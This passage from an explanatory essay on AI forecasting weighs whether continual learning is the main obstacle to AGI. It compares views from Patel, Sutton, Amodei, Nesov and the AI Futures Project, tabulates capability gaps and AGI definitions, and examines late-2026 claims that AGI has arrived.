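Patel also doesn't think continual learning is the last obstacle to AGI, which he defines as AI that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. By 2030 he expects large progress on continual learning and AI revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but he expects to find that AGI also needs "X, Y, and Z." His forecast therefore fits a model with several late components, some of which nobody has listed, better than one with a single slow component.

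According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now heads Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further, saying in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that nobody used to speak of "continual" learning because all learning is continual. He and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so whatever an agent learns in advance is only an approximation that it must keep updating.

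Their argument is a good reason to expect a fixed model to do worse as a job becomes more specialized or its circumstances change. It doesn't show how often the model must be updated, and for many jobs a new model every few months might be enough. Sutton didn't measure his "quarter" either, but if a quarter of intelligence can improve an 80-year-old bound on prime numbers, the parts of intelligence can't be strict complements in every task.

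Sutton thinks continual learning is essential, but he doesn't think it is especially hard. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with methods he and his colleagues have developed. A necessary component like this can arrive early enough that it doesn't delay AGI.

### The case that the problem is easier than it looks

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". In remarks quoted by Khoja and Hiscott, he said that models already learn from their input, and that developers could train them to do that better or update their weights while they work through a long input. He considered these ideas very close to existing ones. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that making systems larger would be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

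Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted more specifically that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, this looks partly right, given how quickly models improved at Epoch's board game and ARC-AGI-3. Much of that progress came from longer inputs, better notes and better training, which fits Amodei's argument.

By a stricter standard, Douglas's prediction has not come true. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to

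- collect its own training data from whatever it encounters;
- work out what problem it is trying to solve;
- take in new information without overwriting old memories.

Keeping notes avoids overwriting a model's weights, and models can partly do the other two in a game, but nobody has shown a model doing all three over months of ordinary work. Patel had predicted that companies would release something in 2026 that counted as progress on continual learning, but that human-level learning was perhaps still 5 to 10 years away. Events in 2026 fit the first part of his prediction about as well as they fit Douglas's, and it is too early to judge the second part.

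It is hard to infer a date for AGI from expert estimates of how much work continual learning still needs. According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy has said the field is three to five big papers away from solving continual learning, and Khoja and Hiscott report that he puts AGI about a decade away. Both could be true if the papers take years to appear or if AGI also needs other advances.

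### More than one missing component

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting online, argues that solving continual learning might not bring AGI any closer. In his account, a model first learns a little about almost everything by predicting huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then makes it very good at particular skills, but developers have to choose those skills in advance and find a way to grade the results. A model can therefore be very good at mathematics but have only shallow skill in a job that nobody trained it for.

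Nesov expects the first systems sold as continual learning to work like models with a very long input. They would remember a firm's documents and last month's conversations, so they would be more useful and might replace more workers, but they would understand what they remembered only at the shallow level of the first stage. To become very good at a new job, a model would also need a general way to practice it. Without one, Nesov doesn't expect AGI between 2026 and 2028. He thinks more computing power could make new kinds of training practical from about 2029.

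In the formula for arrival dates, this is a system with two missing components. If general practice arrives in 2031, the date of AGI is the same whether continual learning arrives in 2027 or 2030.

Epoch's results fit Nesov's account fairly well. Models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, where developers can easily grade the work in training, and worse on tasks that require judgment. However, open-ended work might simply be harder, and learning one skill seems to help somewhat with others.

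One objection is that a model that remembered everything about a job could design its own practice for it by collecting its failures, writing exercises that target them and training on those. Nesov would agree that this could lead to AGI, but he counts it as automated reinforcement learning, not as continual learning alone. Patel considered the same idea in June 2025 and thought it sounded very hard. The number of missing components therefore depends partly on how much one includes under "continual learning".

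### Forecasts from lists of gaps

Khoja and Hiscott based their October 2025 forecast on the abilities in which GPT-5 fell short of full marks. For each one, they looked at recent progress and judged whether closing the gap would require ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a shift that changes the whole field. The table summarizes the main gaps.

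| Gap | Evidence in 2025 | Advance expected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 43.8% for GPT-4o, 70.8% for GPT-5, 88.9% for people | Ordinary engineering |
| Predicting how objects behave | Best models barely better than chance | Ordinary engineering |
| Memory for spaces seen in images | 38.8% for GPT-4o, 59.7% for GPT-5, still below people | Ordinary engineering |
| Making up facts | GPT-5 did so on over 30% of questions, Claude models far less often | Ordinary engineering |
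| Hearing | A startup's voice models beat those of the largest companies | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory storage | Zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 | One breakthrough |

Some of these judgments have better support than others. Visual reasoning improved by 27 points in 15 months, and at that rate models would have matched people by about June 2026. There was no such trend for predicting how objects behave, and Khoja and Hiscott expected progress there mainly because improvements in AI tend to help many abilities at once.

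Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent on the definition by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. The ordinary gaps affect these odds even if each one looks easy to close. Suppose the six abilities other than memory storage each have an independent 95 percent chance of being ready by 2028. The chance that all six are ready is then 74 percent, so the memory breakthrough must have a 68 percent chance for the overall chance to reach 50 percent. Shared causes would make the six more likely to arrive together, so a lower chance of the breakthrough could be enough.

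Evidence since October 2025 makes Khoja's forecast look more plausible, because memory storage was the item he was least sure about and models have become much better at using notes. But the forecast covers only abilities on the list. Todd guesses that a score of 100 percent would still not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test for.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used one of its original methods to estimate when AI would reach the top score on a set of AI research tasks. It then added the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large programs and working without quick feedback. Adding the times assumes that the gaps close one after another. If three gaps take 1, 2 and 3 years, closing them in sequence takes 6 years, while closing them in parallel takes 3.

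In the scenario, earlier abilities can also speed up later ones. If closing the first gap doubles the speed of research, the sequence takes 1 + (2 + 3)/2 = 3.5 years. The basic formula for the latest of several dates omits this effect because it treats each component's date as fixed.

One of the scenario's authors applied this reasoning to continual learning in replies to Patel. In June 2025, the author gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as flexibly as people by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. The author had also pushed the expected start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates AI research, a year later, to 2028. In December 2025, the author still expected events to follow the scenario's order, but more slowly.

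The December reply includes a rough calculation that assumes continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace. After a few years, AI would be able to do nearly all the coding and much of the analysis, so the remaining 5 to 15 years of work would take only 1 to 3. This requires research to go five times as fast. At the 1.9 times that METR estimated for Anthropic, the same work would take about 3 to 8 years. METR's figure also measures progress on well-specified tasks, and research on continual learning might not speed up as much.

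Patel thinks automated researchers that lack a child's ability to learn are very unlikely to discover how to build it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people could still choose the research direction while AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. Anthropic already seems to be working faster with incomplete AI. The size of the speedup therefore matters more than whether AI can do the research alone.

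According to Todd, the AI Futures Project's later model replaces the single term AGI with several milestones. An automated coder could do all of an AI company's programming, a superhuman AI researcher could do all of its research, and a further milestone requires AI to match top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Continual learning might be unnecessary for the first milestone but essential for the last. Todd estimates about a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029.

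### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some people think AGI is already here. At a briefing on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The magazine Information Age, which reported both remarks, notes that Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, so both men had a financial interest in the claim.

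Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, expected to find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. ARC Prize, whose test Brockman had cited, called the model meaningful progress but did not claim that it was AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that the definition of AGI is not stable enough to judge the claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested that it was "sort of" here.

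Walsh is in effect applying the minimum rule, since one childish failure would disqualify the model. Others judge by breadth and don't require a high level at everything. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person does, a test that today's models fail badly. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark.

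The table compares five definitions. The last two columns weigh each one against the late-2026 evidence.

| What AGI has to do | Whose definition | Met in late 2026? | Does it require continual learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Agüera y Arcas | Yes, since about 2023 | No |
| Match a typical skilled adult on a wide range of mental tasks | Google DeepMind (2023) | Partly | Probably for tasks lasting months |
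| Get full marks on ten abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Nobody has published a full test of a 2026 model | Yes, by definition |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | No | Only if workarounds fail in most jobs |
| Fully automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs | Patel | No | Very likely, unless workarounds become much better |

Brockman's claim is therefore hard to defend under OpenAI's own definition. An AI that outperformed people at most valuable work should not fail five out of six freelance projects, as Claude Fable 5 did, or fall short of Epoch's standard on every task, as even newer models did. The claim is easy to defend under Agüera y Arcas's definition, but that definition also implies that AGI arrived years before Astra.

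A shared definition of AGI would settle most of the argument about whether it is here, but much less of the argument about when continual learning will arrive. In June 2025, Patel and the *AI 2027* author gave dates four years apart for the same capability, an AI that learns on the job as well as a person. They disagreed mainly about how much AI would speed up the research needed to build it.
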